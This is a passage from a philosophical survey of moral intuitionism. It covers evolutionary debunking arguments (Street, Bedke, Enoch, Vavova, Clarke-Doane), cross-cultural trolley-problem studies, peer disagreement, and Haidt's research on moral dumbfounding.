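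The quietist could insist that he means more than the expressivist does, because he believes in a moral truth that nobody's attitudes create. But then we can ask again how he knows about it, and "thinking in the right way" may not be enough. The duellists who held that a man must never refuse a challenge also had a right way of thinking about honour, with experts, hard cases and settled conclusions. Scanlon can say that they were wrong about what reasons men have to fight, and he can defend this with further thoughts about reasons, as a mathematician defends a theorem with more mathematics, but the duellists could have defended their code in the same way, with further thoughts about honour.

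## Would true moral intuitions be a coincidence?

Even if people can learn moral truths just by thinking carefully, without any sixth sense, the truth of their intuitions would still need explaining. On the non-naturalist's view, moral facts don't cause anything, so they have no influence on which intuitions people have. If a pupil who has never seen the exam paper hands in forty correct answers, we want to know how it happened. Someone who believes that our moral intuitions are mostly true, and that the moral facts had no effect on them, seems to need a similar explanation.

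### The problem about numbers

Philosophers of mathematics met this difficulty first. In 1973 Paul Benacerraf argued that if numbers exist outside space and time, it is hard to see how anyone could know about them, because knowing a fact seems to require a causal connection with it. Most philosophers have since given up causal theories of knowledge, as Bedke notes, but Hartry Field restated the problem without relying on such a theory. He argued that if mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are mostly true, something should explain why. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, takes from Field the principle that we should stop trusting a theory if our being right about its subject would look like "a huge coincidence". This problem, known as the Benacerraf-Field problem, also arises for moral facts if they have no effects.

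### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, made the problem more pressing by adding an account of where our values came from. Her argument covers judgements about what is good and what people have reason to do, as well as moral ones. It runs roughly like this:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which evaluative judgements people make.
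2. Realists must say either that this influence had no relation to the independent truths about value, or that it had some relation.
3. If it had no relation, most of our evaluative judgements are probably false.
4. If it had some relation, our ancestors must have left more descendants because they could grasp these truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realists must accept either a far-fetched scepticism or bad science.

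In support of the first premise, Street compares judgements that nearly everyone makes with their opposites. People think that they have a reason to help someone who has helped them, and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. They could have thought that a kindness is a reason to injure whoever did it, but creatures who thought so would have had few friends and left few descendants. Chimpanzees also tend to help others who have groomed them or shared food. Street thinks our ancestors inherited crude tendencies, like the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, rather than beliefs such as that one ought to return favours. These tendencies then shaped the judgements people later made. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel called upon to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not resent them for it. Street admits that the biology is speculative,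 and argues only that it creates a problem for realists if it is roughly right.

If selection had no relation to the truth, Street compares us to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by extraordinary luck. One could object that people have corrected their values by reflection for thousands of years. Street replies that we can only test evaluative judgements against other evaluative judgements. If all of them come from a process unrelated to the truth, the ones we use as tests are no more reliable than the rest.

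Another possibility is that selection favoured our ancestors for recognising what was truly valuable, much as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street calls this the tracking account. She compares it with the "adaptive link" account, on which judging that one should look after one's children was useful simply because it led creatures to do so. The adaptive link account is clearer and does not need any independent truths about value. We can see why noticing a predator keeps an animal alive, but a non-natural fact cannot obstruct or injure an animal, so it is harder to see how noticing one would help it survive.

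Finally, the adaptive link account explains more than the tracking account. People have a deep tendency to favour their own group over outsiders, which would have directed their help towards relatives and others likely to return it. If outsiders matter just as much, nobody acquired this tendency by grasping a truth. The adaptive link account also explains why hardly anyone thinks that they have a reason to scream at something because it is purple. The tracking account's only explanation is that this judgement would be false.

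Street argues persuasively that biology can explain our moral intuitions without non-natural truths. It is less clear that a realist who thinks selection was related to the moral truth must say that selection tracked it.

### Bedke's cosmic coincidence

In 2009 Bedke gave an argument that does not depend on evolution. As Hanna (2010), in *Cosmic Coincidence and Intuitive Non-Naturalism*, sets it out, it goes roughly as follows:

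1. Suppose that ethical facts are not physical.
2. Physical events have entirely physical causes.
3. Ethical intuitions are physical events.
4. So ethical facts do not cause our ethical intuitions.
5. If they do not, it would take a cosmic coincidence for our intuitions to track them accurately.
6. If it would take a cosmic coincidence, there is a defeater for these intuitions.

Bedke imagines a man whose intuition is that everyone has a non-natural spirit animal, whose species depends on the person's character, and a woman to whom it seems that invisible, non-natural goblins are at war all around her. Psychology and sociology completely explain his intuition, and a brain tumour explains hers. Bedke thinks they should stop trusting their intuitions once they learn this. We could explain the intuitions without mentioning spirit animals or goblins, and they would be false in most of the ways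 things could have been.

Hanna objects that the same is true of our belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. Past sunrises and facts about our psychology completely explain why we believe it, and tomorrow's sunrise plays no part. We can also conceive of the sun staying down or bouncing along the horizon. Yet the belief is justified. Bedke himself relies on beliefs of this kind, because his evidence that all physical events have physical causes comes from the events that scientists have examined.

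A natural answer to Hanna is that whatever has made the sun rise every day so far, and so led us to expect it, will also make it rise tomorrow. Our belief and tomorrow's sunrise have a common source, so it is no accident that they match. But then step 5 needs more support, because two things can match without it being an accident even if neither causes the other. Bedke would also have to rule out a common source for moral facts and moral intuitions.

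### Sensitivity, safety and explanation

In his encyclopedia entry, Bedke says it is not clear how to state the debunking premise. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* goes further, arguing that the central claim of these arguments has two readings, one that is plausibly true but has no bearing on what we are justified in believing, and one that would matter but is false.

It helps to start with a broken thermometer. Its needle has stuck at 20 degrees, and the room happens to be at 20 degrees. If you believe the thermometer, your belief is true but has several faults:

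- It is not *sensitive*. If the room had been colder, you would still have believed that it was at 20 degrees.
- It is not *safe*. You could easily have had a false belief, since someone might have opened a window.
- The temperature of the room does not help to explain why you have the belief.

Debunkers often seem to have sensitivity in mind. The philosopher Michael Ruse, whom Clarke-Doane quotes, imagined two worlds that differ only in that one has an objective morality, and said that people in both would think and act in exactly the same ways. But to test whether the belief that agony is bad is sensitive, we have to ask what we would believe if agony were not bad. Most realists think the basic moral truths are necessary, so agony could not have failed to be bad. On the standard account of such conditionals, anything would be true if something impossible were true, so the belief passes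 the test trivially.

Less basic moral beliefs can be sensitive in the ordinary way. If my neighbour had done nothing wrong in taking a bicycle, that would have been because, say, its owner had lent it to him, and I could have found this out.

A debunker might insist that we understand the question about agony even though it concerns an impossibility, and that we would obviously still have thought agony bad. Clarke-Doane replies that the same is true of beliefs nobody wants to give up. If atoms arranged in the shape of a chair had not made up a chair, we would still have believed we were sitting on one. If arithmetic had been different, our beliefs about it would probably have been the same.

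To show that our basic moral beliefs are unsafe, a debunker has to show that we could easily have had false ones. Since the basic moral truths could not have been different, the debunker has to show that our beliefs could easily have been. Evolution does not obviously support this. If selection pushed every human population towards caring for its children, we could not easily have believed that children don't matter, because that would have required the evolutionary history of a very different animal. Clarke-Doane points out that the better the evolutionary explanation of a basic moral belief, the safer the belief may be, if it is true.

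The last fault, the lack of any explanatory connection, remains. Clarke-Doane suggests, though he says this is uncertain, that information can undermine a whole class of beliefs only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe. Suppose a chamber could only be at 20 degrees, and the needle of a toy thermometer could only have been painted at 20. A visitor who trusts the toy has a true and safe belief about the temperature. But if she learns that the needle is painted on, she should surely stop trusting it, because for all she can tell the chamber is always at 15 degrees. We can call her belief safe only because we already know the temperature. Likewise, a realist can call our moral beliefs safe only if he can assume they are true.

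### Survival as a third factor

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), Enoch says that realists have to explain why our normative beliefs correlate with independent normative truths. He offers an evolutionary explanation that openly assumes one moral truth. Usually, when two things correlate, one causes or constitutes the other, but sometimes a third thing explains both. Suppose a man has swallowed poison and his doctor believes he will be ill tonight. The illness did not cause the doctor's belief, but the poison caused both.

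Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a philosophy blog, summarises how Enoch applies this to ethics. In steps, his explanation is:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing what helped them to survive, and we have inherited this tendency.
3. By the first step, what helps creatures like us to survive tends to be good.
4. So we tend to value things that are in fact good.

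Enoch can accept Street's adaptive link account in full. On his explanation, our ancestors survived because they valued food, safety and their children, all of which happened to be worth valuing, and not because they recognised that survival was good. So selection bears some relation to moral truth without having tracked it. Street thought a realist could not hold this position.

The first step allows that survival may be good only because the living can enjoy other goods, and that the world might be better without some especially evil creature. Enoch doesn't think the correlation is very strong, since people make plenty of moral mistakes. But if they started with roughly the right values, they could improve on them by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies. A father who sees why his daughter's pain matters may come to see that a stranger's pain matters for the same reason. Street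 objected that reflection starts from contaminated judgements, but on Enoch's account those judgements were not so bad.

A weak correlation may still be too little for an intuitionist like Ross, who thought he *knew* that injuring people counts against an act. Raiding a neighbouring tribe for its grain might help a family survive, even though it injures people. Enoch's explanation gives us reason to expect that some of our moral beliefs are true, but it doesn't identify which ones, so we would have to rely heavily on reflection to find them.

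Enoch's explanation also leaves some luck unexplained, since selection arguably just happened to favour something good. Enoch answers that it is not clear selection could have favoured anything but survival and reproduction. He adds that he has replaced many coincidences, one for each true moral belief, with a single one. If that one has no explanation, realism is somewhat less plausible but not refuted.

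Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, call such replies "minimalist" because they do not require a realist to reduce moral facts to natural ones or to say that moral facts influence our beliefs. Korman and Locke reject these replies but describe them as the dominant response to debunking arguments.

### Is Enoch allowed to assume that survival is good?

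We would expect natural selection to have given us the belief that survival is good whether or not it is true. Street therefore calls assumptions like Enoch's "trivially question-begging". Darwin speculated that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers". An intelligent bee could copy Enoch's argument, starting from the premise that whatever strengthens the hive is good and concluding that bees have trustworthy intuitions. If any creature can vindicate its own values in this way, we learn little from such arguments about whose values are right.

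But we defend our eyesight in a similar way, with beliefs about light and retinas that we got by looking. That research could have shown that our eyes are unreliable, though, while it is hard to see how Enoch's explanation could have counted against the values he started with. So his explanation should not make anyone *more* confident that survival is good. But it may be enough for him if he has no reason to become less confident.

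Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, asks whether evolution gives him such a reason. She considers two principles that could take a debunker from the influence of evolution to the conclusion that we should give up our moral beliefs:

- If you have no good reason to think that your belief is true, you cannot rationally keep it.
- If you have good reason to think that your belief is mistaken, you cannot rationally keep it.

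In both cases, a good reason has to be independent of the beliefs in question, or Enoch could answer the debunker by pointing out that survival is good. But a debunker who relies on our having *no* such reason to think our moral beliefs are reliable proves far too much. If we set aside everything we have learned through our senses, we have nothing left to show that our senses are reliable. We also lose the theory of evolution. This is general scepticism, which doesn't depend on any claim about evolution.

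A debunker who relies on our having good reason to think we are *mistaken* avoids this problem, but she has to show that the beliefs that helped our ancestors differ from the true ones. She could say that it was once useful to distrust people who looked different, and that racism is wrong. But the claim that racism is wrong is a moral belief, and she has asked us to set those aside. Vavova argues that without any moral beliefs, we have no idea what morality is like. For all we know, it requires us to throw ourselves off cliffs, or it exactly matches the beliefs selection gave us, so we can't say that we are probably wrong. Vavova concludes that the more beliefs a debunker attacks, the weaker her case is likely to be.

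This explains why the visitor with the toy thermometer is worse off than we are. She knows that rooms can be at many temperatures, so a number painted on a toy is likely to be wrong. Street tries to give a similar reason to expect error in ethics by pointing out that many coherent sets of values are possible and only one is right. Vavova answers that there are also countless coherent sets of beliefs about everything else.

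A debunker can avoid Vavova's dilemma by attacking realism without asking anyone to doubt their moral beliefs. Bhogal's *Explanationism vs Modalism in Debunking (and Theory Choice)* describes a line of thought that treats the coincidence as evidence against combining non-naturalist realism with the claim that our moral beliefs match the moral truths. We could then keep our moral beliefs and give up the realism, as Street wants. If what is valuable depends on what we value, it is unsurprising that the two match. A drawback of this view is that bees who valued killing their brothers would not be mistaken.

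Clarke-Doane objects that people don't usually respond to debunking like this. If we find out that a compulsive liar told us about a new species of bird, we stop believing in the bird, and don't conclude that birds depend on our beliefs. That is true, but many philosophers have thought that value might depend on our beliefs, while few people have thought this about birds. And if nobody is asking us to doubt our moral beliefs, Enoch can use them, since antirealists can also believe that survival is good. His explanation then removes much of the coincidence. The antirealist's only remaining advantage is not having to say that selection happened to favour something independently good.

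### Are numbers any better off?

Some debunkers think evolution threatens ethics but not arithmetic. Richard Joyce argues that we can't explain how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors without assuming that it is true. If there is one lion to the left of a bush and one to the right, someone who adds them up to zero may walk out and get eaten.

Clarke-Doane replies that the danger comes from the lions, not the numbers. We can use logic to say that there is a lion on the left, a different lion on the right, and no others, without referring to numbers. A philosopher who thought that numbers don't exist would have just as good a reason to stay behind the bush. It may take a stronger logic to explain why arithmetic is useful in general, but Clarke-Doane notes that our knowledge of that logic is often considered about as mysterious as our knowledge of numbers. He also denies that we could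 explain our reliability just by showing that the explanation of a belief implies its truth. Every explanation implies all the truths of logic, but this doesn't explain how people came to be good at logic.

So if coincidence undermines our moral beliefs, it seems to undermine our beliefs about numbers too. But the accuracy of our mathematical beliefs may be easier to explain. A reader of Philosophical Disquisitions suggested that mathematical truths are so closely connected that our ancestors could have learned a few from the physical world and worked out the rest, whereas knowing that survival is good tells us much less about the rest of morality.

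Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, points to a deeper difference between moral and mathematical beliefs, though he thinks the moral ones are no worse off in self-evidence, proof or support from experience. Euclid's parallel postulate is true in some geometries and false in others, and a mathematician who is not describing physical space can study either kind. If mathematical reality is rich enough to contain something that fits every consistent theory, it is no great coincidence that our theory fits something. A moral realist can't give this answer about the surgeon with five dying patients. If one moral theory permits killing the healthy patient and another forbids it, we still have to decide whether to do it, even if each theory is true of its own kind of "permission". Clarke-Doane concludes that practical questions are objective in a way that mathematical ones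 are not, but he thinks we can explain this only by denying that practical questions are about facts.

### Who has to explain the match?

In *No Coincidence?* (2014), Bedke directs the coincidence argument at first-order normative beliefs in general, so he does not see it as a special problem for intuitionists. A coherentist who accepts non-natural moral facts also has to explain why beliefs that fit one another should fit the facts. Scanlon avoids the dilemma as Street stated it because he does not say that selection tracked the truth about reasons, but *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that his relaxed realism faces another version.

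An intuitionist could respond by giving up non-naturalism. Natural facts have effects, so perhaps selection made us good at noticing the ones that are also moral facts. Street replies that this does not solve the problem. Suppose that what is good for Ann is whatever she would want herself to want if she were fully informed, as the naturalist Peter Railton proposed. Then it is not surprising that her values are a guide to her good. But if she changed enough, a long life would stop being good for her, so Street counts this view as antirealist. A naturalist who says instead that a long life is good for Ann whatever she would want has to explain how evolved creatures identified the right natural property as goodness.

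Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) defends the view that normative talk often expresses truths that don't depend on our minds, and that we know many of them. Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) discusses Williamson's reply to Street's criticism of the "Cornell realists", naturalists such as Sturgeon. Clarke-Doane himself argues that even if Williamson is right that we have this knowledge, knowing as a matter of fact what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do. An intuitionist could answer, as Prichard might have answered Korsgaard, that a man who really knows he ought to keep his promise has nothing left to settle.

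## Does moral disagreement undermine intuition?

Evolution may explain why people share so many moral intuitions, but they do not share all of them. In 1955 Bertrand Russell wrote that he saw "no logical objection" to the theory that we know ethical truths by intuition. According to Skelton, Russell still thought the theory had a "grave drawback", because people disagree about what they ought to do.

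Critics have turned this drawback into an argument against self-evidence:

1. If a moral principle is self-evident, everyone who understands it accepts it.
2. For every substantive moral principle, some people understand it and do not accept it.
3. So no substantive moral principle is self-evident.

The first premise, that anyone who understands a self-evident truth believes it, would follow from Locke's definition of self-evidence. It would not follow from Audi's, on which understanding a self-evident truth justifies believing it but does not compel belief. The second premise, that some people who understand Ross's principles reject them, looks true, since Moore rejected the principle about promises.

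This reply answers the argument as stated, but critics have a stronger version. Sidgwick, Moore and Ross spent years thinking about promises and understood the question as well as anyone has. If Ross's principle is self-evident, all three had good justification for believing it, yet only Ross believed it. Careful people who have good justification for a belief usually end up holding it. So, as Bedke explains the worry, we would expect moral philosophers to come to agree on any truths that people can grasp just by understanding them. Unless intuitionists can explain the disagreement in some other way, it is evidence, though not proof, that the principle isn't self-evident.

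### Explaining the disagreement

Early intuitionists tended to attribute moral disagreement to shortcomings in the people who disagreed. Clarke mentioned stupidity and corruption, Price thought some people grasp moral truths only faintly, and Ross said people need a certain maturity to see them. But John Balguy, writing in 1728, admitted that even "philosophers and men of letters" had doubted self-evident moral principles, and he presumably did not think all of them were stupid or corrupt.

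These explanations account for much moral disagreement. Self-interest explains why a factory owner may be slower than his neighbours to see anything wrong with emptying dye into the river, and immaturity explains why a toddler sees no reason to return a borrowed toy. But Moore and Ross were both mature adults, and neither stood to gain from the answer. An intuitionist can still say that one of them grasped the principle only faintly, but unless he has independent evidence of this, he is only repeating that one of them was wrong.

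Huemer's account of error, unlike Clarke's, gives people reason to doubt their own intuitions as well as their opponents'. In 2008 he suggested that culture, evolution, self-interest and strong emotion all distort ethical intuitions, and that people tend to overgeneralise when they have abstract intuitions. He therefore puts more trust in formal intuitions about how "better than" works. This is awkward for Ross, because formal intuitions do not tell anyone what to do, and his principles are just the sort of abstract claim that could come from overgeneralising. Someone who sees that ordinary promises matter might wrongly conclude that every promise does, including one to a dead uncle about a shop with no customers.

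Another reply is that many moral disputes are about non-moral facts. Suppose one cook boils lobsters alive and another refuses to, only because they disagree about whether lobsters feel pain. They may both think it is prima facie wrong to cause undeserved pain, in which case a zoologist could settle their argument. The same goes for two people who argue about the death penalty because they disagree about whether it deters murderers.

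But a third cook might accept that lobsters feel pain and say that only human pain matters. This reply also doesn't help much with philosophers' invented cases, because the story sets the facts. Some readers may doubt that one man's body could stop a trolley, but those who accept the story still disagree about whether to push him.

An intuitionist can say that people who disagree about the footbridge case disagree about how much each consideration matters, not about which considerations are relevant. Both sides may agree that saving five people counts in favour of pushing the man and that killing him counts against it. Ross thought there was no rule for weighing such duties, so he would have expected people to disagree about the case.

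They may agree less than this suggests, though. A utilitarian accepts that the man's death counts against pushing him, as anyone's death would. But Ross thinks the fact that this would be *killing* him counts further against it, and she doesn't. So they disagree about what is relevant, just as Moore and Ross did about promises. Many disputes about sex are also of this kind. Some people think there is something wrong with two men sleeping together, and others think nothing counts against it, so they have no common considerations to weigh.

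This reply also makes it harder to use verdicts about cases as evidence. If people have no self-evident way to weigh five lives against a killing, an intuitionist arguing against utilitarianism should not rely much on his verdict about the footbridge. He can rely more on his verdict about the surgeon, since hardly anyone defends killing the healthy patient.

### Trolleys around the world

If intuitions are seemings, it also matters whether the same things seem true to different people. Psychologists have tried to find out by asking people in many countries about trolley problems.

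*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) used Moral Machine, a popular website that mainly studied self-driving cars but also let visitors answer the traditional trolley cases. About 70,000 people did so, in 10 languages, with at least 200 from each country. They looked at pictures of a man beside a railway and chose what he should do.

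Besides the switch and the footbridge, the website included a "loop" case. The side track leads back to the five people, and the trolley stops before reaching them only because it hits the one person on the loop. As in the footbridge case, the man in blue needs a person's body to stop the trolley, but he doesn't have to push anybody.

In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice one person in the switch case, less willing in the loop case, and least willing on the footbridge. The averages across countries were 81%, 72% and 51%.

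The last figure is surprising, since philosophers usually say that most people think it is wrong to push the man. The sample may partly explain this. Of the about 20,000 participants who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Awad and colleagues also cite research in which between 45% and 60% of people born after 1990 accepted sacrifices like the one on the footbridge.

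Acceptance of sacrificing someone varied a good deal from country to country. People in China and Japan were much less willing to do it than people in the United States, although Asian countries also differed widely from one another. The gap in acceptance between the switch and loop cases was small and fairly constant across countries, while the gap between the loop and footbridge cases varied more, which suggests that culture affects how people react to pushing.

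Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated some American experiments in 45 countries. They tested whether people's judgements depend on whether the agent uses physical force on the victim and whether he intends the victim's death. Physical force affected judgements in Western, Eastern and Southern countries. In Western countries its effect also depended on intention, but the evidence for this elsewhere was inconclusive. They found no strong link between people's answers and how individualist or collectivist their culture was. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this research, people in all 45 countries were more willing to sacrifice someone in the switch case than in the footbridge case.

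Most of these participants could use a computer, but other studies have looked at people who live very differently. The same review describes a study in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua, where indigenous participants were less willing than Canadians to sacrifice one person to save several. But Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, found that people in a horticultural community in Nicaragua were highly willing to do so. So small, traditional societies do not all differ from industrial ones in the same direction.

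The order of the three cases gives intuitionists some support. If people in Vietnam, Brazil and Finland all find it worse to push a man than to divert a trolley, they are probably not just repeating a local custom. Awad and colleagues think basic features of human thinking explain the order, although *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they gave no evidence for this.

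But people can agree about the order and still disagree about what to do. Two people may both think pushing is worse than pulling a lever but disagree about whether the man in blue should push. In an average country in this study, people split almost evenly on that question, so people disagree within cultures at least as much as between them. And if physical force is morally irrelevant, the agreement about the order might be partly a mistake that people everywhere share.

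### How much do intuitions vary?

Trolley cases cover only a small part of morality. Knobe (2019), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, cited 30 studies in which an odd pattern of intuitions found in one group also appeared in others. Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accused him of cherry-picking and cited 100 studies that had found differences by culture, age, sex, religion, social class and other factors. Excluding three very large studies, these together had more than 93,000 participants.

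The list is less damaging to moral intuition than its length suggests. Only about half of the studies concern morality, and the rest cover topics such as knowledge, free will and the reference of names. Stich and Machery count personality and thinking style as "demographic", and they don't report how large the differences were. They also looked for studies that had found differences, which is a fair way to answer Knobe but doesn't show how common such studies are. One entry, a study of 8,778 people by Banerjee, Huebner and Hauser, is on the list because it found a difference between men and women, although its title begins "Intuitive Moral Judgments Are Robust Across Variation in Gender".

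Knobe, in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, accepts that the differences are real but thinks the similarities are often more striking. In a large enough study, two groups can differ by a statistically significant amount even though most people in both give the same answer. However, his best examples come from topics that people rarely discuss, such as whether someone who turns out to be right by luck really knew. Parents teach their children about right and wrong but not about questions like these, and Knobe suggests that this might make moral intuitions vary more than others, which would be a problem for moral intuitionists in particular.

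Stich and Machery also argue that philosophers' intuitions often differ from everyone else's. They describe two studies by Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, with about 2,100 participants in total, in which philosophers' judgments about whether someone knew something were very different from those of both other academics and the general public. One of Starmans and Friedman's hypotheses is that philosophical training creates an "echo chamber". The studies were not about ethics, but they complicate the demand that moral philosophers converge, because if philosophers did all come to agree about promises, a critic could say that they had only trained one another to agree.

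### What people say and what seems true to them

These studies record what people report, and reports may not reveal intuitions. A consequentialist may approve of the surgeon's plan on a questionnaire even though it still seems wrong to him, and so appear to lack the intuition. Bedke points out that two people could start with the same intuitions and reach opposite theories after reflection.

People's answers may also depend on what they expect others to think of them. Other research has found that people have less trust in someone who is willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Awad and colleagues therefore looked at relational mobility, which is how easily people in a country can make new friends and leave old ones. People were less willing to endorse a sacrifice in countries where this was harder. The correlation between relational mobility and endorsement was 0.67 for the switch,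 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. People who cannot easily replace their friends may keep an unpopular opinion to themselves, in which case their intuitions might be the same as everyone else's. But Awad and colleagues think the pressure might also change what people find thinkable, and then their intuitions would differ too.

An intuitionist can fairly use this point against questionnaire studies that report differences, such as those between Chinese and American intuitions, but it applies equally to studies that report agreement. Philosophers who write that "most people have the intuition" that the surgeon acts wrongly have usually relied on much less evidence than a questionnaire provides.

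### A box of thermometers

Suppose people's intuitions do differ. On Huemer's view, my intuition still gives me some justification unless I have a defeater, so the question is whether learning about the differences gives me one. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares someone who relies on such an intuition to someone who takes one thermometer at random from a box of a hundred, knowing that some are unreliable. If it reads 20 degrees, that person hardly has good reason to believe the room is at 20 degrees.

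It depends on how many are faulty. If only one is, the reading is excellent evidence. Disagreement can tell us the *least* number of people who must be wrong. If there is one right answer about the footbridge, at least 49% of people in Awad's average country missed it, so someone chosen at random had at best a 51% chance of being right. That is little better than tossing a coin. For the switch, the chance was at best 81%. (The website made people choose, so if the man in blue may do either, neither group need be mistaken.)

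These figures apply only to the cases they come from. Intuition can be reliable about some moral questions and unreliable about others. People who split evenly about the footbridge case may all agree that it is wrong to torture babies for fun. They could all be mistaken about torture, but their disagreement about trolley cases gives us little reason to think so.

Bedke thinks that Sinnott-Armstrong overstates his case, because conflicting reports do not always defeat what we learn from our senses. If I see a cat on the sofa in good light and a friend says the sofa looks empty to him, I will be puzzled but still believe the cat is there, though I might doubt my eyesight if ten friends said the same.

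This is right when disagreement is rare. I can trust my eyes over my friend's report because people rarely disagree about cats on sofas, so it is likelier that he is joking or has a problem with his eyes than that I am mistaken. The same is true of intuitions that nearly everyone shares. But a person with a firm intuition about the footbridge is more like someone who sees a cat when half the people in the room do not. She needs some reason to think her half sees properly, and the firmness of her intuition is a poor reason if the others are just as firm in theirs.

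### Who counts as a peer?

She might reply that the others are worse judges than she is. Philosophers call someone an epistemic peer if he is about as well placed as you are to get the answer right. If two equally experienced birdwatchers get the same view of a bird, and one thinks it is a buzzard and the other a kite, both should become less confident. But if one of them finds out that the other has never seen a kite, she can reasonably stick to her opinion.

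Audi and Enoch have each suggested that if someone does not share your intuition, that may itself be some evidence that he is not your peer. This is sometimes obviously right, though it can look like cheating. If a man sincerely told us that he saw nothing wrong with setting fire to a cat, we would remain as sure as before that it is wrong and conclude that his moral judgement was faulty, even if he had seemed sensible until then.

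But anyone can reason this way. A slaveowner can decide that abolitionists are not his peers because they deny that some people are fit only to serve. So a person's disagreement should lower our opinion of him only as far as we were entitled to be confident in the first place, and we should weigh it against whatever else we know about him. We know nothing else about the man with the cat that could outweigh what he has told us. But Ross had plenty of evidence that Moore was a good judge, since Moore was clever and careful and agreed with him about most of what people ought to do. If Ross's only reason for thinking less of Moore's judgement was that Moore was wrong about promises, that reason was weak, and Ross should have been somewhat less certain than he was.

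Ross need not have given up his principle, though. Moore may have rejected it because of his theory, even though it still seemed true to him. If so, he shared Ross's intuition but overruled it. This is harder to say of Sidgwick, who reported that the rule about promises was not self-evident to him.

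## Are moral intuitions only gut reactions?

Moore and Ross still disagreed about promises after years of thought, but most people condemn the surgeon's plan within seconds of hearing it. Some psychologists think such quick judgements are emotional reactions, which people then defend with whatever reasons they can find. If they are right, a philosopher who uses the surgeon case to attack a moral theory may be arguing from a gut reaction.

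### What psychologists mean by "intuition"

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, defined a moral intuition as "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment". It comes with a feeling of liking or disliking, and the person is not aware of having weighed any evidence. Psychologists often attribute such judgements to "system 1", their name for fast, automatic and effortless mental processes, as opposed to the slow, deliberate reasoning of "system 2".

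In Huemer's sense, a person has an intuition when a proposition seems true to them as they think about it. This need not be sudden or emotional. Sidgwick's axiom that one person's good matters no more than another's may seem true only after much reflection, and few people feel anything when they consider whether A must be better than C if A is better than B and B is better than C. A gut reaction can also occur without an intuition, as when a diner recoils from a plate of fried insects without any proposition about insects seeming true to him. Bedke points out that defining intuitions by their speed would include hunches and impulses that justify nothing. But some states are both gut reactions and intuitions in Huemer's sense. A reader who has just heard about the surgeon may feel horror, and it may also seem true to her that the operation would be wrong.

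Psychologists mostly want to know what causes moral judgements, while intuitionists want to know what justifies them. A radiologist who sees a fracture at a glance is justified in believing it is there, even if she doesn't know how she spotted it, whereas a man who reasons for an hour from his horoscope can end up with an unjustified belief. So even if all our moral judgements were quick and automatic, we would still need to ask whether the process that produces them is any good. Haidt said that he was describing how people make moral judgements, not how they ought to make them, and he cited evidence that following moral intuitions can have disastrous results in public policy.

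### Haidt's lawyer

When Haidt wrote, the leading approach in moral psychology came from Lawrence Kohlberg, who gave people dilemmas and studied their reasoning. In the best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz has to decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. This approach treats people as judges who consider harm, rights and fairness before they reach a verdict. Haidt thought they were more like lawyers, who already have a side and look for arguments to defend it.

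Haidt called his alternative the social intuitionist model. A person has an intuition, which produces a judgement, and then looks for reasons to support it. Her reasons may change other people's minds, but mainly by triggering new intuitions in them. People also pick up judgements from their friends without hearing any reasons. If a friend tells you how badly Robert treated her, you will probably think worse of Robert without considering his side.

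Haidt accepted that people sometimes reason their way to a judgement alone, or imagine themselves in someone else's place and so have a new intuition. He thought this was rare, except perhaps among philosophers.

Some of Haidt's evidence came from stories about offensive but harmless acts, such as a family eating their dead pet dog. In a 1993 study of Americans and Brazilians by Haidt and two colleagues, most participants agreed that nobody was hurt, yet they usually said the acts were wrong. Participants' answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their answers about whether it was harmful. Haidt also reinterpreted an older finding that people who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception. Other psychologists had assumed that the belief led to the opposition. He pointed out that people might dislike abortion first and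 adopt the belief to support their verdict.

### Julie and Mark

In Haidt's most famous story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who are both at college, decide to have sex while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and keeping the secret makes them feel closer.

*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reported interviews with about 30 University of Virginia students, who responded to this story and others. The interviewer played devil's advocate. If a student worried about inbreeding, for example, the interviewer could point out that the siblings had used contraception. At first 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did. Many of the rest ran out of reasons but didn't change their minds. According to Haidt, they said things like "I don't know, I can't explain it,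 I just know it's wrong." He and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

The study was very influential for its size. In *Our multi system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) describe people's inability to justify strong moral convictions as a central motivation for thinking that moral judgement is intuitive. But the study never appeared in a journal, and the 68% who still condemned the siblings may not all have been dumbfounded. A student may stick to her verdict because she has a reason the interviewer hasn't answered.

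Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that most of the students had such a reason, because they did not believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate parts of it from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that sex would not harm the relationship and 20 for the claim that it would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

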